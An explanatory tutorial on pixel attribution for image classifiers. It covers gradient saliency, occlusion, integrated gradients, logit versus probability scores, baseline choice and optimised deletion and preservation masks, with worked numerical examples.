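# Gradient saliency and occlusion masks: how to find the pixels a neural network responds to, and when to trust the result

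## What an attribution map is meant to show

An attribution map records how much each pixel of an image matters to one output of a trained neural network. It holds one number per pixel, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives a typical example, in which a standard classifier reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for the output "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, which the network had confused with a cow, perhaps because its training photographs contained few black sheep.

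Attribution maps are harder to interpret than to make, because a pixel can "matter" to a network in several senses. Two methods often highlight different pixels for the same network and photograph without either being wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

### From pixels to a score

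A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image classifier is a function that takes this list, x, and returns one number for each category in its training data.

Between input and output the numbers pass through layers. A layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. That function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer produces a raw number for each class c, the logit S_c, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

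P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

An attribution map concerns a single output number, the score, written f(x). Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, allow the score to be either a logit or a probability, while Sarpong and Commey use the logit. The probability of a class can change even when its logit doesn't. If "dog" and "cat" are the only classes and both have a logit of 2, the probability of "dog" is 0.5. If hiding the cat then lowers the "cat" logit to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.88, although the "dog" logit is still 2.

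The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_i. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when one input value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 150,528 of them in one backward pass.

The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. Sums and compositions of such functions again consist of straight pieces, which is why *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) treats every feed-forward ReLU network as a piecewise linear function. (This is true of the logits; the softmax bends the pieces.) Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, describe such a network as a collection of linear models, each valid in its own region of the space of images:

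f(x) = w_k · x + b_k for every image x in region k

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The gradient is w_k everywhere inside a region and jumps to another value at the border. For example, with a single pixel x, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0 for x < 0, slope 1 for 0 < x < 1, and slope −1 for x > 1.

### Three questions behind one heatmap

Someone looking at a bright patch on a heatmap may take it as an answer to any of these:

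- Sensitivity: which tiny changes to the pixels would move the score?
- Contribution: how much did each pixel, with the value it has in this image, add to the score?
- Necessity and sufficiency: which pixels can the score not do without, and which would hold it up on their own?

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow over ten years to a total of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar in x₂ returns almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in x₁, so C is far more sensitive to x₂. But an investor who put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂ ends up with $105,000 from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂, so x₁ contributes more to the total even though C is more sensitive to x₂.

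The terminology is inconsistent. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) uses "saliency" for contribution, but in work on images a "saliency map" is very often a plain gradient.

In a network the two quantities can be completely different. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) raises this as an objection to gradients, because the score may have flattened out at the given image, leaving a zero gradient even for a pixel that determined the score. Nielsen and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, yet the pixel x is the only input and so accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1. The same can happen in a very confident classifier, when there is so much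 evidence for a class that slightly more or less does not change the score.

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, for piecewise linear functions in general, no map can show both sensitivity and contributions. To measure sensitivity, they required the map to stay the same as long as the image stays within one linear region. To account fully for contributions, they required that the score be recoverable from the map and the image together. Even a linear model of D pixels has D weights and a bias, which is one number more than a map can hold. They addressed this by attaching importance to the network's biases as well as to the pixels.

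They also give an example of the conflict, using a function of two pixels that equals x₁ + 3x₂ while both are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. The images (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) lie in the same region, with gradient (3, 1), so at both of them the score is more sensitive to x₁. Integrated gradients is a contribution method that averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, it gives (10, 6) for (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) for (1.5, 1.5), because two thirds of the line to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where the score is more sensitive to x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret call this result counter-intuitive. It is if the reader wanted the map to show sensitivity, but 2.5 and 3.5 are a valid account of how the score got from 0 to 6.

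A contribution is always measured relative to a baseline. For the investor, the baseline was having invested nothing. For a photograph, it is an image that supplies the values for missing pixels, and it may be black, grey or a blurred copy of the input. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of baseline matters, using f(x) = x₁x₂ at the image (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns one half to each pixel when the baseline is (0, 0). It assigns the full output of 1 to x₂ when the baseline is (1, 0), since only x₂ has changed.

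A pixel's contribution to the score doesn't show whether the pixel is necessary or sufficient for that score. For the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), setting either pixel to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each pixel is necessary and neither is sufficient. For max(x₁, x₂) at the same input, setting either pixel to zero leaves the score at 1, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Any method that treats the two pixels alike and makes their contributions add up to the score must give each pixel one half in both cases, so it produces the same map for both functions.

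In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used masks, which are arrays of numbers between 0 and 1 where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it. An optimiser searched either for the smallest deletion that makes the score collapse or for the smallest part of the image that preserves it. If the score is the product of two pixels, deleting one is enough to make it collapse, but preserving it requires both. If the score is their maximum, both must be deleted to make it collapse, but keeping one is enough to preserve it.

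Photographs contain a great deal of this redundancy. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle remains recognisable when any one pixel is missing, and much less so when a whole wheel is. A list of numbers for single pixels cannot easily record this difference. Ancona and colleagues state that, for the five contribution methods they compared, the numbers for a group of pixels add up to the effect of removing the group, for groups of every size, only if the network behaves linearly. In the product x₁x₂, for example, removing either input lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, but removing both also lowers it by only 1.

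### The linear case

Most of the confusion between sensitivity and contribution already appears in a linear classifier, f(x) = w · x + b. An example with three pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, is f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 1.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values x | (0, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Score f(x) | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient w | (3, 1, −2) | (3, 1, −2) |
| w times x, pixel by pixel | (0, 1, −1) | (3, 0, 0) |
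| w times (x − 0.5), pixel by pixel | (−1.5, 0.5, 0) | (1.5, −0.5, 1) |

The gradient is the same for A, B and any other image. The product of w and x differs from image to image, and its entries add up to the image's score minus 1, the score of an all-black image. The bottom row shows the same calculation with mid-grey as the baseline. The first pixel of image A is black, so it contributes nothing relative to black and −1.5 relative to mid-grey.

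Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the linear model to motivate gradient maps. In a linear model, pixels can be ranked by the size of their weights w, and a deep network is approximately linear close to a given image. Fong and Vedaldi objected that a linear model's gradient is w for every image, and a map that never changes with the image can hardly explain what is in it. They multiplied the image x by a mask m and took the derivative with respect to m at the point where every entry of m is 1. This gives the gradient times the image, pixel by pixel, which for a linear model is w times x. I would not call either side wrong, because w correctly measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel but is a poor measure of how much each pixel contributes to it.

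### Gradients and grey squares

Both basic techniques for images date from the last weeks of 2013. Simonyan and colleagues took a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, computed the derivative of a class logit with respect to every pixel, and displayed its magnitude. They reasoned that if a small change to a pixel has a large effect on the logit, the pixel probably lies on the object. They credited Baehrens and colleagues, who had used a similar technique on Bayesian classifiers in 2010.

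Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, published at a conference the following year, did without derivatives. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The value for a patch p is

f(x) − f(x with patch p replaced by grey)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's late layers responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel. So part of an image can strongly activate a feature inside the network without being what the classification mainly depends on.

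Occlusion covers a patch of the image with a grey square, leaving the rest unchanged, and measures how much the network's output changes. It takes one run of the network for every position of the square, whereas the gradient takes a single backward pass. The map also depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with squares of several sizes, and the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

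### Faithful and plausible

A map is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it agrees with what the network responds to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models and warned against confusing the two. They worry about a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

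People cannot tell whether a map is faithful to the model by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the map. Comparing a map with boxes that people have drawn around objects has the same flaw. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a network that labels a picture "car" because of the road. A faithful map would highlight the road and score poorly, because the road is outside the box around the car.

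Ancona and colleagues compared two attribution methods on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, integrated gradients gave high values to the empty centre, and occlusion of single pixels did not. Most viewers would probably have preferred the integrated-gradients map, because it was tidier and an empty centre is a sensible clue to a zero. The researchers then blanked pixels one by one in the order given by each map. The occlusion order changed the score faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, and the integrated-gradients order did so after that. They attributed this to occlusion ranking pixels by their individual effects and integrated gradients ranking them by their effects in combination with other pixels.

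Faithfulness needs a stated test, and different tests can favour different maps. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify the model by design. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes researchers assessing faithfulness through proxies whose results vary across tasks and models.

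Two proxies for images come from Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as a tester removes pixels from the image, most important first, and a low area is good. The insertion score is the area under the corresponding curve as the tester adds pixels to a baseline image in the same order, and a high area is good. With invented numbers and five steps:

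| Share of pixels removed or added | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each step is a strip of width 0.2 whose height is the average of its two ends. The areas of the strips add up to a deletion score of 0.265 and an insertion score of 0.665. A map that ranked background pixels too high might give deletion probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and a worse deletion score of 0.545. However, some of any drop in probability may come from damage to the picture rather than the loss of evidence.

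### The order of work

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item checklist for reporting an attribution. It covers the question first, then the method, then the evidence. For a single photograph, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose the score: which class, and whether its logit or its probability.
2. Make the map, by a method that fits the question, and write down the baseline image if there is one.
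3. Check its stability, by repeating any random steps and by changing the image slightly.
4. Test it, both for dependence on the trained weights and for the effect of the highlighted pixels on the score.
5. Draw a conclusion no wider than the test.

The last step, generalising from one photograph, is the easiest to get wrong. Hiding the wheel with Zeiler and Fergus's grey square lowered the probability of the correct label in that photograph. This doesn't show that the network recognises cars by their wheels, because that claim covers thousands of other photographs.

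## Computing a gradient map

The backward pass returns three derivatives for each pixel of a colour photograph, one per colour channel. Turning them into a picture takes several seemingly cosmetic decisions that can change which pixels appear to matter.

Simonyan and colleagues set out the core of the procedure, and later papers added steps for display:

1. Run the photograph through the network and pick a score, such as the logit of the most probable class.
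2. Backpropagate from the score to the pixels, leaving the weights as they are.
3. Merge the red, green and blue derivatives of each pixel into one number.
4. Keep the signs or take absolute values.
5. Cap the few largest values.
6. Rescale the result and draw it as a heatmap.

Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, as they did with their classifier's predictions. Their published maps are therefore probably smoother than a map from a single backward pass.

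### From derivatives to a picture

To merge the colours, Simonyan and colleagues gave each pixel the largest absolute value among its three derivatives. Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, used the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Another option is simply to add the three derivatives up. The choice can reverse the order of two pixels:

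| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives for red, green, blue | (0.5, −0.4, 0) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The score is sensitive to the hue of pixel A, because more red or less green would raise the score, but hardly to its brightness. For pixel B, the score is sensitive to brightness but hardly to hue. The sum ranks B above A because it measures how the score changes when all three channels rise together, which makes the pixel lighter.

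The sign of a derivative shows whether raising or lowering the pixel's value would raise the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that whether the sign is useful depends on the images. In MNIST, the handwritten digits are always white, so a positive derivative is evidence for the digit. For ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps. One possible reason is that a ball produces positive derivatives when it is white on a dark background and negative ones when it is dark on a bright background. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise found that gradient methods consistently depended on absolute values.

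Taking absolute values can also hide the difference between positive and negative values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The rims of the lesions received positive values and their interiors negative ones, so the researchers concluded that the network was focusing on the boundary. Absolute values would have highlighted both the rims and the interiors. Signs also matter when comparing maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced one disputed finding about randomised networks partly to an analysis that had ignored signs.

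Capping the values keeps a few extreme pixels from darkening the rest of the map. If one derivative is 100 times as large as any other, a colour scale that includes it shows every other pixel at 1% brightness or less. Smilkov and colleagues found that a cap at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent this. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, that cap shows about 500 pixels at full brightness and hides the differences among them, so anyone looking for the single most influential pixel has to check the uncapped values.

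The final rescaling removes the overall size of the gradient, so a map whose largest derivative is 0.001 looks as bright as one whose largest derivative is 10. The brightness of two maps can be compared only if both use the same scale.

### Logit or probability

Differentiating the softmax function gives the gradient of a class probability in terms of the logit gradients:

∂P_c/∂x_i = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x_i)

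The factor P_c is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map removes it. The bracket subtracts the probability-weighted average of all classes' logit gradients from the logit gradient of class c. Unlike a logit map, a probability map therefore shows evidence for class c relative to the other classes.

In the earlier photograph of a dog and a cat, both logits are 2 and both probabilities are 0.5. Suppose that a pixel on the cat raises the "cat" logit at a rate of 1 and has no effect on the "dog" logit. The pixel's value is 0 in the logit map for "dog" and 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25 in the probability map. Taking the absolute value turns −0.25 into 0.25, so the cat appears bright in the probability map for "dog". The cat does affect the probability of "dog", by lowering it, but a viewer could easily conclude that the network mistook the cat for a dog.

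Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for a similar reason when synthesising images that maximise a class score. An optimiser can raise a probability merely by lowering the logits of other classes. Probabilities also cause a numerical problem. When the network is nearly certain, the bracket is close to zero, so small irregularities left over from training can dominate it, and the rescaling then magnifies them. In the backdoor benchmark, gradient methods localised better with logits, although their results varied a good deal between the two scores.

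However, logits have a more basic weakness, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derived from the softmax function. Add the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = e^g exp(S_c) / (e^g Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c

∇(S_c + g) = ∇S_c + ∇g

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes every logit gradient by ∇g but leaves every probability the same for every image. g can be almost any function. If g(x) = v · x, where v is a picture of a teapot, then ∇g = v, and the teapot appears in the logit map for every class and every photograph.

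*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. The alteration made all the logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer without affecting the probabilities. Heatmaps based on logits then highlighted the upper left corner whatever the photograph showed, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit gradient is meaningless on its own, and they advise practitioners to avoid such maps. This seems somewhat too strong. Ordinary training uses only the probabilities, so the training objective does not determine g. But this does not show that g is misleading in ordinary networks, and Srinivas and Fleuret themselves ask why logit gradients usually look so sensible.

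They hypothesized that the logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this model rather than the classification. They tested this with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training that brought the implicit model closer to the real images made the gradients better at identifying pixels the network could do without, while training that moved it further away made them worse. The training that improved the gradients also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. The result supports the hypothesis but doesn't explain why standard training should produce a good implicit model.

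A simple way to avoid the problem is to compute the map for the difference between two logits, such as S_dog − S_cat. The function g cancels out, and the difference equals log(P_dog/P_cat), so the classifier's probabilities determine it completely. The map then shows only which pixels favour "dog" over "cat".

### When the score has levelled off

The choice of score does not help with saturation, where the score has stopped responding to the evidence. The previous section showed this for a single input. With two inputs, hiding them one at a time fails as well. Let

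f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

and take the image (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. One could think of a photograph with two dogs in it, either of which is enough to push the "dog" score to its maximum.

At (1, 1) the inputs sum to 2, well above the ceiling of 1, so a small change to either input leaves the score at 1 and both derivatives are zero. Hiding either input alone also leaves the score at 1, since f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1. The gradient map and a map made by occluding one input at a time are therefore both blank, even though hiding both inputs lowers the score to 0.

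Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by collecting gradients on the way from the baseline image x′ to the image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the image changes gradually from the baseline to the input. In the example, the point on the line at α is (α, α), where the score is min(2α, 1). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 as long as α is below 0.5, and 0 after that. Hence

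IG₁ = (1 − 0) · (∫₀^0.5 1 dα + ∫_0.5^1 0 dα) = 0.5

The calculation for x₂ is identical, so each input receives 0.5. The two values add up to the full rise of the score from 0 to 1.

The two values add up to the rise in the score because of a general property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness follows from the chain rule, which gives the rate at which the score changes along the line as Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. The integral of this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 is both the total change in the score and the sum of the integrated gradients, so the two are equal. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. A pixel with an attribution of 0.02 accounts for 0.02 of the change in the score, whereas a gradient of 0.02 is only a rate. Completeness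 also makes summing the natural way to merge colour channels, because any other way would change the total.

A program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check on the approximation. With 5 steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the derivative in the example is 1 at two points and 0 at three, so each input gets 0.4 and the sum is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, each input gets 0.48 and the sum is 0.96. If the sum is too far off, the program should take more steps.

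A correct sum shows that the arithmetic is right, but different ways of dividing the total can give the same sum. For min(x₁, x₂) at the image (1, 3) with a zero baseline, x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the image, so integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders. Whichever input comes second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets one half. Both divisions add up to 1, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

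The values of 0.5 also don't show that the score is saturated. The function (x₁ + x₂)/2 gets the same values at (1, 1), even though hiding one input halves that function's score. And if the baseline for min(x₁ + x₂, 1) is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the score is already 1 at the start of the line, so both inputs get zero.

### Multiplying by the input

Integrated gradients multiplies the integral by (x_i − x′_i). Gradient times input, which Fong and Vedaldi derived from their mask, is a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two methods agree for a linear model with a zero baseline. Without the multiplication, integrated gradients could not be complete. Multiplying also tends to make maps look simpler and sharper, though this advantage is more doubtful.

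Some of that sharpness comes from the photograph itself. Suppose the gradient map has a uniform value of 0.2 around a boundary between black pixels, coded as 0, and white pixels, coded as 1. After multiplication, the black side has the value 0 and the white side 0.2, so the map shows a crisp edge that came entirely from the photograph. Nielsen and colleagues call this problem input dominance and point out that the input does not depend on the network. For some of its figures, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also scaled the photograph's pixels by the attributions, which brings in the photograph's detail a second time.

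A map made by multiplying the gradient by the input can never show a pixel whose value is zero, however large its gradient. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the map cannot highlight the ball. Integrated gradients hides pixels that match the baseline, so a grey baseline makes grey objects disappear from the map.

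The colour that zero represents depends on how the images were prepared. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average from their training images, so zero meant an average colour. For their network, gradient times input would blank out pixels close to that average and leave black ones visible.

### Two networks that behave alike

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this dependence on the coding of pixels into an experiment. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. It reached an accuracy of 98.3%. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. The second network had the same weights, and only the biases of its first layer differed. If the pixels shift by m, changing each bias from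 b to b − w · m cancels the shift:

w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

The two networks compute the same numbers for every digit from the first layer onwards. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should therefore give both the same map, a requirement they called input invariance.

The linear classifier from the previous section is f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 1. If we subtract 1 from every pixel, the bias has to rise from 1 to 3 to keep the output the same.

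| | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0, 1, 0.5) | (−1, 0, −0.5) |
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (3, 1, −2) | (3, 1, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 1, −1) | (−3, 0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (0, 1, −1) | (−3, 0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |

Kindermans and colleagues observed the same pattern on the digits. The plain gradient maps of the two networks were identical, as were those of guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back. Gradient times input gave different maps, and so did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the same map for both. (SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, passed or failed along with the method it was averaging.)

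They then made the black baseline fail too, by shifting the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant amount. Their baseline was a uniform image filled with the smallest pixel value in the data, which no longer corresponded to black after the new shift, and the checkerboard showed up in the maps. In a last experiment, they chose a hand-drawn cat s and looked for a shift m that would make gradient times input produce it. They solved (x + m) · ∂f/∂x = s for m, pixel by pixel, and limited the shift so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the explanation of a digit with both gradient times input and integrated gradients.

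One possible reply, based on the table, is that zero is white in the second coding, so a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a black image in one network and a white image in the other. We should expect different answers from these two comparisons. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* had already defined an attribution as relative to a baseline. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state a matching requirement called affine scale invariance. If the units or zero point of an input change, and the model and baseline change with them, the attribution should stay the same. Their example is a model that uses temperature, which should give the same attributions in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Because 0°C and 0°F are different temperatures, a baseline of zero has to be converted along with the data.

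Integrated gradients meets this requirement if the baseline x′ shifts with the input x, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. The shift m can be a constant, a checkerboard or an image of a cat. The experiments where the method failed shifted the data but not the baseline.

The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong when the baseline is specified only as a number, not that integrated gradients misdescribes a network when the baseline is a definite picture. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use a vector of zeros. A user who does not know how the pixels were prepared cannot tell what picture those zeros represent. Kindermans and colleagues were also worried about sound and text, where nobody would notice an artifact equivalent to the cat.

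Integrated gradients also requires the user to choose a baseline image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says the baseline should score near zero and contain no signal. It recommends a black image, though it notes that random noise would also qualify. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) instead places a neutral baseline on the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided between classes, so a black image is not necessarily neutral.

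The plain gradient needs no baseline and passed every shift test, but it also depends on how the input is coded. If a program codes red from 0 to 255 and leaves green and blue between 0 and 1, with the weights adjusted to match, the red derivatives become 255 times smaller. Red then nearly disappears from a map that takes the largest absolute value across the channels. Integrated gradients does not change, because the difference between image and baseline in the red channel grows by the same factor of 255.

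## Learning an occlusion mask

A gradient map shows the effect of only tiny changes to the pixels, and Zeiler and Fergus's grey square hides only one patch of a fixed size at a time. Fong and Vedaldi combined the two ideas by using gradients to choose which parts of the image to hide, so the hidden region can have any shape and consist of several pieces. The finished mask serves as the attribution map.

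### The masked image and the two objectives

With a mask m and a baseline image b, the network receives this mixture in place of the photograph x:

x̂_i = m_i · x_i + (1 − m_i) · b_i

The baseline can be an average colour, random noise or blur. Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur, and used the mask to set its strength at each pixel. A pixel with mask value 1 stays sharp, a pixel with value 0 gets a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and values in between get a weaker blur.

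The deletion mask minimises

λ · Σ_i (1 − m_i) + f(x̂)

and the preservation mask minimises

λ · Σ_i m_i − f(x̂)

Here f is the probability of the chosen class, and λ is the penalty for each hidden pixel. Without the penalty, hiding the whole image would be a good deletion mask. If λ is 0.001, hiding 100 pixels adds a penalty of 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.1.

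### Gradient descent on the mask

Even if every pixel could only be kept or hidden, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 2^50,176 possible masks. No program can try them all, so the search has to improve one mask step by step. For a fixed baseline, the chain rule gives the direction of each step:

∂f/∂m_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∂f/∂x̂_i

For a colour image, the program adds up the three channels. When searching for a deletion mask, it lowers m_i if this derivative is greater than λ and raises it otherwise. The program therefore hides a pixel further as long as doing so lowers the score faster than it raises the penalty.

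After each step, the program computes a new gradient at the current masked image. The search can therefore find evidence that matters only once other evidence is masked, which a single gradient misses. Integrated gradients uses images on a line fixed in advance, whereas each image in a mask search depends on the earlier gradients.

The search can still get stuck. For the saturated score min(x₁ + x₂, 1) from the previous section, a mask that starts at (1, 1) stays there, because the score's derivatives are zero and only the size penalty acts. At (0.4, 0.4), both derivatives are 1, so a search that starts there hides both inputs as long as λ is below 1.

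In their supplementary materials, Fong and Vedaldi report trying starting masks that were random or filled with 0, 0.5 or 1. They got the best results by starting with a blurred disc in the centre of the image. They used the smallest disc that achieved at least 99% of the drop in probability caused by blurring the whole image. Saturation is probably one reason this helped.

The published settings for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable.

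| Part of the method | Setting |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, 300 steps, learning rate 0.1 |
| Mask | 28 × 28 values, enlarged eight times to 224 × 224 |
| Smoothing of the enlarged mask | Gaussian, standard deviation 5 |
| Replacement | Blur, standard deviation up to 10 |
| Jitter | Random shift of 0 to 3 pixels at each step |
| Size penalty | λ₁ = 0.0001 |
| Smoothness penalty | λ₂ = 0.01, exponent β = 3 |

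The full deletion objective is then

λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β + average of f over the random shifts

where ∇m is the difference between neighbouring mask values. The sums run over the 784 values of the small mask, so hiding the entire image costs only 784 × 0.0001, or about 0.08. For a class with a probability of 0.9, that is a small price. For a class with a probability of 0.05, it is more than the search could possibly gain by hiding everything.

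### Two patches, either of which is enough

The two objectives can give different masks even when the search works perfectly. In the earlier example f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), either input is enough to hold the score up. Let the two inputs stand for two patches of an image. With a baseline of zero, the masked score is max(m₁, m₂). The costs for λ = 0.3 per patch are:

| Mask (m₁, m₂) | Score | Deletion cost | Preservation cost |
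|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), keep both | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| (1, 0), hide the second | 1 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| (0, 1), hide the first | 1 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| (0, 0), hide both | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Preservation has two equally good answers with no pixel in common. Which one the search finds depends on where it starts. From (0.9, 0.8), it raises the first value and lowers the second until it reaches (1, 0), and from (0.8, 0.9) it ends at (0, 1).

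Deletion has one best mask, which hides either both patches or neither, because hiding only one adds λ to the loss with no benefit. The loss is 2λ if both are hidden and 1 if neither is, so the best mask hides both when λ is below 0.5 and neither when λ is above 0.5. Partly hiding the patches doesn't change this. If both mask values are M, the loss is 2λ + (1 − 2λ)M, which is lowest at M = 0 when λ is below 0.5 and at M = 1 when λ is above 0.5.

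A preservation mask that shows only the first patch is therefore no evidence that the network ignores the second. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, make the same point about preservation in general: it finds the smallest sufficient set of features and can leave out other relevant ones. They combined the two objectives, so that the kept part must hold the score up and the rest of the image must not. In the example, with the same price per patch, this gives a cost of

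−max(m₁, m₂) + max(1 − m₁, 1 − m₂) + λ(m₁ + m₂) = 1 − (1 − λ)(m₁ + m₂)

which is lowest when the mask keeps both patches, for any λ below 1.

On 500 ImageNet photographs, Brinner and Zarrieß compared their masks with Fong and Vedaldi's. They kept only the top-ranked 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of each image, and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell below its original value. The average shortfall was 0.196 with their masks and 0.260 with Fong and Vedaldi's for ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and 0.139 and 0.174 for a vision transformer. Their method also smoothed the mask differently and used several baseline images, so the joint objective may not explain the gain. They isolated the effect of the joint objective only on text. For film reviews, removing the highlighted words lowered the probability by an average of 0.518 with the full objective and 0.304 without the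 deletion half.
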